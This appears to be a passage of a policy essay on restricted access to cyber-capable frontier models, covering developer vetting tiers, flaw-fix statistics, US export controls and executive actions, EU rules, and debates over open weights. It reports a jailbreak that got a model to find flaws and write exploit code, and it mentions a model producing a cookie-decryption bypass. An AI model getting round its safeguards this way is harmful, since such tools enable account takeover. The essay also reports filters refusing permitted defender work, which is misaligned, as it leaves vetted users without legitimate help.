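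Users approved for Blue can therefore get very little of the most dangerous material, while those approved for Red can get nearly all of it. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a way for a program to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies. A thief could use such a program to take over someone's accounts, so it is very important to vet Red users correctly and monitor what they do.

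OpenAI's vetting of individuals includes a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals must also sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Organisations describe their intended use, make formal attestations and accept OpenAI's binding terms.

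### The programmes in late 2026

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. On October 6 Anthropic opened a tiered scheme to applicants and moved Glasswing's members into its highest tier. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; two-day target for a decision |
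| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of past work, background checks; two-week target, currently running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government; no target date |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and security key for individuals; a separate process for organisations |
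| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced research and testing of exploits | Individuals and organisations | Separate approval, and a further one for GPT-6 Cyber |

Both companies keep some restrictions. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage in all tiers, and OpenAI's newest general model, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. OpenAI also monitors use, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts connections only from approved internet addresses. Monitoring is a problem for defenders because their requests may reveal their clients' weaknesses. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that competing developers have a commercial reason to monitor less, since customers may prefer the company that watches them least.

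Anthropic keeps its biology filters on in every cyber tier, so approval for security work doesn't unlock any biology uses. Organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research must apply for that purpose. OpenAI has launched a trusted-access programme called Rosalind Biodefense, according to a headline on the aggregator Feedbagel.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of May 22, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

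Detailed figures exist only for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. On November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, with more than half of those flaws reported without outside review. The projects had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%.

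Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck calculated a much lower fix rate of 0.8%, or 202 fixes for 26,153 findings. It divided by every possible flaw, including thousands that nobody had checked or reported. By that method, the November figure would be 1.7%.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his security blog, found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic released no details and asked for trust instead. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic replies that details would help attackers until a patch is out. Until then, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later check the published details against it. The fingerprints answer part of Schneier's objection, but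 they don't cover what partners find in their own code. The published results are good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but weak evidence that Anthropic chose the right partners, because nobody knows what the organisations it excluded would have found.

OpenAI has given less evidence about its own programme. The 3,000 serious flaws it reported as fixed in April came through Codex Security, a scanning product, rather than trusted access. In August it said its own staff had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find flaws, including more than 400 in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model took less than a day to complete some tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks.

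The low number of fixes supports a common objection to these programmes, that access is of little use to an organisation without people to act on the results. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Staff to make the repairs may have mattered more than access to the restricted model.

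Both developers have responded with help for maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that secure open-source software. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet. More than 30 projects, including Python, had agreed to join when ITPro reported on it. Credits buy more use of Claude, which can draft patches, but somebody still has to review each patch.

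### Hospitals and utilities

A small hospital or water company has even fewer people to spare. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that restricted access may widen the gap between organisations that can pay for security and frequent targets that cannot, such as schools and water utilities. Glasswing's first named partners were mostly large technology companies, and power, water and healthcare were poorly represented until June.

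Applying can be difficult for a small organisation. From December 15, Anthropic's lowest tier will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept ordinary API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a model. These precautions are sensible, since an attacker could gain access through a poorly protected hospital, but they favour organisations that already have good security.

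The developers reply that most hospitals don't need direct access. Anthropic is working with security vendors to put Mythos inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. Such a product might send customers a list of patches without letting them ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI has a similar partner programme, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports partnerships with 16 security vendors. *Asymmetry by Design* recommended this route for the energy sector in 2025, because one vendor can protect many operators that have no AI specialists.

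This is a good answer for hospitals that can afford the products. It also makes the choice of vendors more important, because a vendor without access may not be able to match a competitor that has it.

### Commercial interest and refusals without appeal

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both considering going public, sell dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were also sales channels, because Anthropic offered the preview through their cloud services.

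None of this proves that Anthropic favoured its business partners. *Asymmetry by Design* had listed seven of the eleven, counting the Linux Foundation for Linux, as examples of keystone defenders a year earlier, so a neutral gatekeeper might have picked much the same list. The conflict of interest matters more when a developer has to choose between two similar security vendors and one is the bigger customer. Anthropic has partly conceded the point by suggesting that an independent body of private and public organisations might be the best home for such work in the medium term.

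Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect, and Anthropic has now published some. A small firm that tests clients' security, for example, can qualify for the Red Team tier with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence. But Anthropic also judges the second application, and can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

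OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, which fits badly with the company's promise of clear, objective criteria. Secrecy can help keep out impostors, who could correct their next application if they knew exactly why the last one had failed. An independent reviewer could examine the reasons in confidence, but neither programme's rules provide for one.

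Outsiders can't tell how often the vetting goes wrong, because neither company's programme pages give an error rate. OpenAI has acknowledged one technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were affected. The company's 95.0% figure measures how often a model completes requests, so it doesn't show how accurately the company vets applicants.

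Even a fairly accurate check could turn away many honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom ten are attackers and the rest are defenders. A check that catches nine of the attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of the defenders would exclude about 500 defenders and still admit one attacker. A developer could improve its check only by following up on both the applicants it accepted and those it refused, and outsiders could judge the result only if the developer published the numbers.

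The filters also block some permitted work by people who have passed the vetting. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and Anthropic tells approved users to expect some blocks. The companies answer that they are still refining the filters and that anyone they turn down can keep using the public models. Those models are adequate for routine work such as code review, but they do not help a tester whose job is to prove that an attack works.

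### Refusing customers by country or ownership

Developers also refuse whole groups of customers without examining them individually. Anthropic already declined to serve China and some other countries, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that some had been using foreign subsidiaries to get around the earlier ban. OpenAI likewise does not offer Daybreak in every region and cannot approve applicants where it is unavailable.

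*Asymmetry by Design* treats ownership as one criterion among several, alongside an organisation's security record and its suppliers. A ban based on ownership makes that criterion decisive. Such a ban is easy to apply and leaves less room for favouritism, but ownership is a poor guide to what a particular team will do. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore may maintain software that people use worldwide, but its security staff cannot use Claude to look for flaws, however good their record is. An intelligence service can also set up a front company with acceptable owners.

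The ban's effect also depends on what alternatives its targets have, and Chinese companies can use capable open-weight models made in China. Like any business, Anthropic can reasonably refuse to supply a government it considers dangerous. But deciding which countries count as adversaries is a matter of foreign policy, and understanding its own model does not help a developer much with that decision.

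## The case for government control of access

Governments already decide which foreign countries and companies count as adversaries, and every exporter must follow those decisions. Supporters of government control would have governments decide who gets access to frontier models too. They also point out that voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, an argument that also came up in the dispute over military uses of Claude.

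Governments also know things that developers' own checks could miss. An intelligence service may have learned that a foreign military is collecting flaws in a certain kind of industrial software, or that an applicant whose business registration looks in order is a front for spies.

A government can also bind every company in its territory, so a developer that holds back a dangerous model doesn't lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, 2026, endorses a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a transparent and fair process.

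The US government began to control access that summer without any such law.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

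In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if it was, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer could also work with officials to select those partners. Officials who examine a model early are inspecting it, and they control access only when they help decide who else gets it.

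A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Under a standard clause, it also gives nobody a right to enforce against the government in court, so a company that officials leave off a partner list can't sue on the basis of the order. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government has no veto over launches, but says the voluntary terms might become part of government contracts and industry standards. Ten days later the government used a different law that let it act much faster.

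### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

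Lutnick cited legal powers but did not explain the danger. Officials told Anthropic more verbally. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws when jailbroken this way, and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, switching off Fable took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

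Officials gave a different account. According to Digital Today, a US official said the government acted because Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said Amodei had rejected requests to fix them or halt the model. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company that considers a flaw trivial may well decline to withdraw its product. The two sides mainly disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and the government published no findings that would let others judge.

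Few people inside the government seem to have checked the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

In response to the pressure, Anthropic trained a new, stricter filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

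### Approved partners and the return of general access

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an attached Annex A, to their foreign employees or to its own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable remained unavailable.

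OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day, but made them available only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that officials had requested the limit and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The request came from the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

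The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but they could not share how officials reached their decisions.

General access came back within weeks. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Mythos returned first to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with officials over access for its other partners. GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

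The day before, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described the government as giving OpenAI a "green light" after further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

That described the law fairly on July 8, when the export controls had ended and the executive order ruled out licensing, but poorly in June, when Anthropic needed a licence to give Mythos to any foreigner outside Annex A. OpenAI's case is less clear, because nobody has published a legal order to the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn against a public release without approval. Even a polite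 request would have been hard to refuse two weeks after the same administration had forced a competitor to switch off its best product.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry find, confirm and repair software flaws in critical infrastructure. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces the clearinghouse to section 2(d) of the June order. That week CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need the government's explicit approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of the approvals. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* includes both the report and another denial, from an official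 who said participation was "voluntary".

Section 2(d) tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating scans and distributing patches, and contains nothing about choosing a developer's customers. The closest thing to a published basis for the reported approvals is a voluntary clause in section 3 about selecting trusted partners together.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and presented it to selected companies on August 4. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, which involves officials from several offices, the developer must keep the model in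 a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Open models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. By then, companies were competing for "trusted partner" status, which gives them access to advanced models before the public, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described how little anyone outside the administration understood about membership. The framework was still secret on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

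As of early December 2026, anyone can use Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2, and Congress has passed no law on approving frontier models. The government's influence is more visible with the restricted versions, where Anthropic and US officials together review applicants for the company's most permissive cybersecurity tier.

### How a chat session could count as an export

Lutnick's first letter relied on an unusual rule in US export law that can apply to people who never leave the country. If a company in California shows controlled technical plans to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France, which lawyers call a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule.

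Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department applied the idea by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered every foreign national. He also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

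A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably qualify, but Fable's users receive only answers. The export bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau took the same view of remote software, and which were still on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that legislators think the bureau lacks that power now.

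The department could answer that access lets foreigners copy a model indirectly. In distillation, a group sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that export rules do not treat the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation would.

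Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another basis, which is that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something the rules already cover. That would cover some answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. Anthropic might also have claimed an exception for software that is already widely available. That exception reflects the kind of free speech concern that also arose over encryption exports.

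Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled these questions. The power therefore remains available, but its limits are uncertain.

The episode also showed that nationality is a poor test for access to an online service. A company can usually estimate where a user is, but location doesn't reveal citizenship. The ban covers a French student in Boston but not an American roommate. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check the documents of hundreds of millions of people. Nationality is also a poor guide to what people will do with a model, as is company ownership. The second letter largely dropped the nationality test by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. A developer's trusted-access programme works the same way, except that here the Commerce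 Secretary decides who gets access.

### Licensing in all but name

Critics accuse the administration of creating a licensing system without asking Congress. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do. Once the government had shown that it could remove a company's product from the market, its requests no longer needed legal force. Conner worries most about abuse. Under secret rules, an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's.

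No evidence shows that anyone has done this, but the treatment of Anthropic looked uneven. On June 22 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with hacking skills comparable to Mythos's, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found far less political pushback. OpenAI offered that model only to vetted users, while Fable was open to the public, which could explain the difference. But Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, and the directive covered it anyway. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude at the time, which made it harder to believe that security was the only motive.

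The administration's defenders can reply that it faced a new danger and used the powers it had. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Some people in the industry also want the government involved. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called its role "super important" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), although investors told Axios that they wanted rules rather than case-by-case decisions. The objection is therefore stronger against how the government acted than against its having a role.

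### Secret criteria and established companies

There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the criteria secret. If a detailed hacking test were published, foreign governments would learn what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just under the threshold. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned Axios that laboratories might game any benchmark the government uses to decide how to regulate them.

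This justifies a classified test, which the June order requires, but not keeping the procedure secret too. Officials could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and what a trusted partner must do to qualify without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also favours companies that the government already briefs. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. A small company that is catching up can't tell when the framework will start to apply to it, while its larger competitors can plan their releases around the review. This problem remains even if, as the administration could argue, smaller and open-source developers need the briefings less because the framework covers only the most capable closed models. Security firms that officials leave off a partner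 list are at the same disadvantage as vendors that a developer turns down.

### Allies without notice

Foreign customers, in US-allied countries as well as in China, lost access to Fable and Mythos overnight in June. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that they would conclude they should not build their future on American AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the cut-off as a spur to projects already under way, such as the European Commission's plans for home-grown AI tools and a British "sovereign" model that will involve the arms company BAE Systems. Countries that can't afford a frontier model may turn to open Chinese models.

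The government can reply that it restored access within three weeks, that Anthropic has continued to expand Glasswing abroad, and that no state promises foreigners permanent access to technology with military uses. These replies are fair, but they don't help a foreign bank decide whether to depend on the next model. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

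Foreign competition also weakens the claim that a government can bind everyone. Washington can bind American companies, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the week Gold Eagle began. The model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won’t play by our rules." A national rule can still gain time when American developers are well ahead, but much less when a foreign model can do the same work, as Anthropic reported of the flaws that led to the June directive.

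### Inspection and approval by statute

The European Union has chosen a more public method. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Each demand for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

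These powers let officials inspect a model, but not approve its customers one by one. Another article allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that applies to the whole market. RUSI's analysis treats the published legal basis as the main difference from the US approach. It also notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator, and that the EU's accompanying code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

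Readers can compare the arrangements by asking whether the gatekeeper publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions, allows an appeal, and accepts independent review.

| Arrangement | Published criteria | Reasons given | Appeal | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' cybersecurity programmes | In part | Limited; OpenAI withholds details of failed checks | New application to the same company | None in the programmes' rules |
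| June 12 directive | No | Legal powers cited, danger not explained | Within the Commerce Department | None beforehand; a customer sued afterwards |
| Government-approved partner lists | No | None made public | No published route | No published route |
| August framework | No | Not public | Not public | Officials from several offices, all in the administration |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, in law | Yes, with each demand for access | Court challenge to fines | Outside experts may evaluate; courts review fines |

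The directive leaves less room for appeal than the table shows. A company ordinarily appeals an export decision to the under secretary in charge of the bureau. In June that was Kessler, who reports to Lutnick, and Lutnick had signed the letter. The 2018 export law also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people usually challenge US agencies in court. Someone who sues has to make a narrower argument, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

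On these tests, the developers' programmes had faults but did slightly better than the US government in 2026. A small security firm can at least read what Anthropic expects of it. The accountability that is supposed to distinguish a government from a company also depends on voters and legislators knowing what officials have done. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) shows that members of Congress, relying on public accounts and conversations with experts, had to write to the department to ask about the directive.

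Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace informal approval with a legal requirement that developers get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) as one of three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

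A statute would at least be public. Unless Congress exempted the new regulator from the Administrative Procedure Act, as it did with export controls, the regulator would have to give brief reasons for a refusal and defend them in court if the developer sued. Its independence would be harder to secure, since it would be part of the department that sent the June letter. Requiring approval in advance also makes the developer and its customers wait. Under the MONITOR Act, nobody outside the company could use the model until the regulator had finished, whereas people can keep using a model during a European inspection.

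A law could let officials restrict a model at once for a short period and require them to justify the restriction afterwards. This would address the objection officials may raise that open procedures are too slow for an emergency. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic released the models, faster than any ordinary licensing process could. Conner proposes a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. Officials may also object that open procedures would expose intelligence sources, but a judge could examine secret evidence in private, as US judges already do when the government applies for foreign intelligence surveillance warrants.

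## The case for wide access

No American rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and the White House's August framework does not cover open models. Some people see this as a security gap, while others think that capable models should be widely available, or soon will be regardless of what anyone decides.

The last two views are easily confused, but they differ on what should happen when a developer has just built a dangerous model. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, holds that a tool this general should be available to everyone, and he would not want the law to stop the developer from publishing it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would gladly keep some capabilities from terrorists, but thinks that lasting restriction will fail and that society should use the time before it does. She would want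 the developer to wait while everyone else prepared.

### Howard's objection to gatekeepers

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responds to a proposal to set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps to license them. He treats a model as a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a computer that refuses to email a blackmail threat but still does everything else. So a regulator who insists that a model be safe in anyone's hands can achieve this only by keeping the model itself from users and giving them a narrow service instead.

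When a company offers a model only as a service, its staff can still retrain it, study its insides and use it to build a better one, but its customers can't. Howard expects anyone who wants power to go after that fuller access. A large company or a government could train its own model for about $100 million at 2023 prices, and criminals could bribe or blackmail someone into copying one. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the companies that hold the models, or on the board that licenses them. Howard fears that everyone else, with only the service, would end up dominated by those with full access.

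He would hold people liable for harmful uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect dangerous equipment directly. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than policing every computer. He compares opening up AI to extending education and the vote, which most societies once reserved for an elite.

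Howard says that nobody can stop model files from spreading, and also that restriction would leave a few people with overwhelming power. These claims conflict, because if files spread that easily, many people would soon have that power. He can reconcile them by saying that copies reach the rich and the ruthless first. That may be true of stolen models, but it fits 2026 poorly, because companies published the leading open models themselves and anyone could download them.

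Howard's trust in the honest majority also suits some harms better than others. Most people are honest, as he says, and thousands of honest programmers can repair software faster than a few vandals can break it, but honest people can't recall a virus that someone has released. Howard also wrote that society had time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. Progress in the three years since has made that estimate very hard to defend.

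The practical part of his case has held up better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists as one benefit of open weights that some safety research, including its own, needs them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, without having to apply to anyone first.

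Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, made a similar point when it launched the next version, GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. These developers and teams find it hardest to get into a trusted-access programme.

### Why matching a capability gets cheaper

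Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* relies on two cost trends. Training the best model costs more every year because developers keep using more computing power. But once someone has reached a given level of performance, matching it soon becomes far cheaper.

To use invented numbers, suppose the best model costs $100 million to train in the first year. Each year after that, the cost of training the best model triples, while the cost of matching the first model falls by two-thirds.

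| Year | Cost of training that year's best model | Cost of matching the first year's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $300 million | $33 million |
| 3 | $900 million | $11 million |
| 4 | $2.7 billion | $3.7 million |

A law covering every model that cost at least $100 million to train would include the best model each year. From the second year on, it would miss new models as good as the first year's best. To keep covering those, the government would have to lower the threshold to $3.7 million by the fourth year and monitor many more organisations.

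Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, which are the most advanced systems at any given time, and fixed-capability targets, which are set levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Restrictions suit frontier targets better because training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which few buyers can afford and a government can hope to track. Toner thinks export controls on chips could realistically limit how many players can train models at that scale, but the same controls would not stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

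A given misuse requires a fixed level of capability, so a three-year-old model that could help someone make smallpox would still be dangerous even though better models exist. To keep that ability scarce permanently, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, whereas the materials for a nuclear bomb have not become steadily easier to obtain. Toner wrote that work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the delay at a year or less in August 2025.

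### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes treating the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare before it happens.

To defend against hacking, she suggests warning the operators of critical infrastructure, helping them change their practices, and building the newest models' skills into ordinary security software. To defend against biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, investing in vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. She describes these as sketches from a non-expert. Much of this work doesn't involve AI, so a city government or a hospital could begin without access to a frontier model.

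Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying publication of a capability, and Toner supports targeted restrictions for that purpose. Testers can lengthen it by spotting the capability sooner, for instance through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. When Toner wrote, she thought models were already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that the buffer for that capability had begun.

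A developer that plans to publish its model's weights can still delay their release briefly as a precaution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date.

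Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, or AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because she is much less hopeful that society could adapt to an AI system that escaped human control.

### The case for lasting restriction

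Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the opposing case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind it. AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, some groups will certainly try, and society can't yet stop them reliably. If a single success could kill millions, a buffer that ends before the defences are ready is not enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely, by three means:

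- *Compute security* means tracking advanced chips, so that malicious groups can't gather enough of them.
- *Information security* means guarding the weights of models that could cause a catastrophe.
- *AI safeguards* are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

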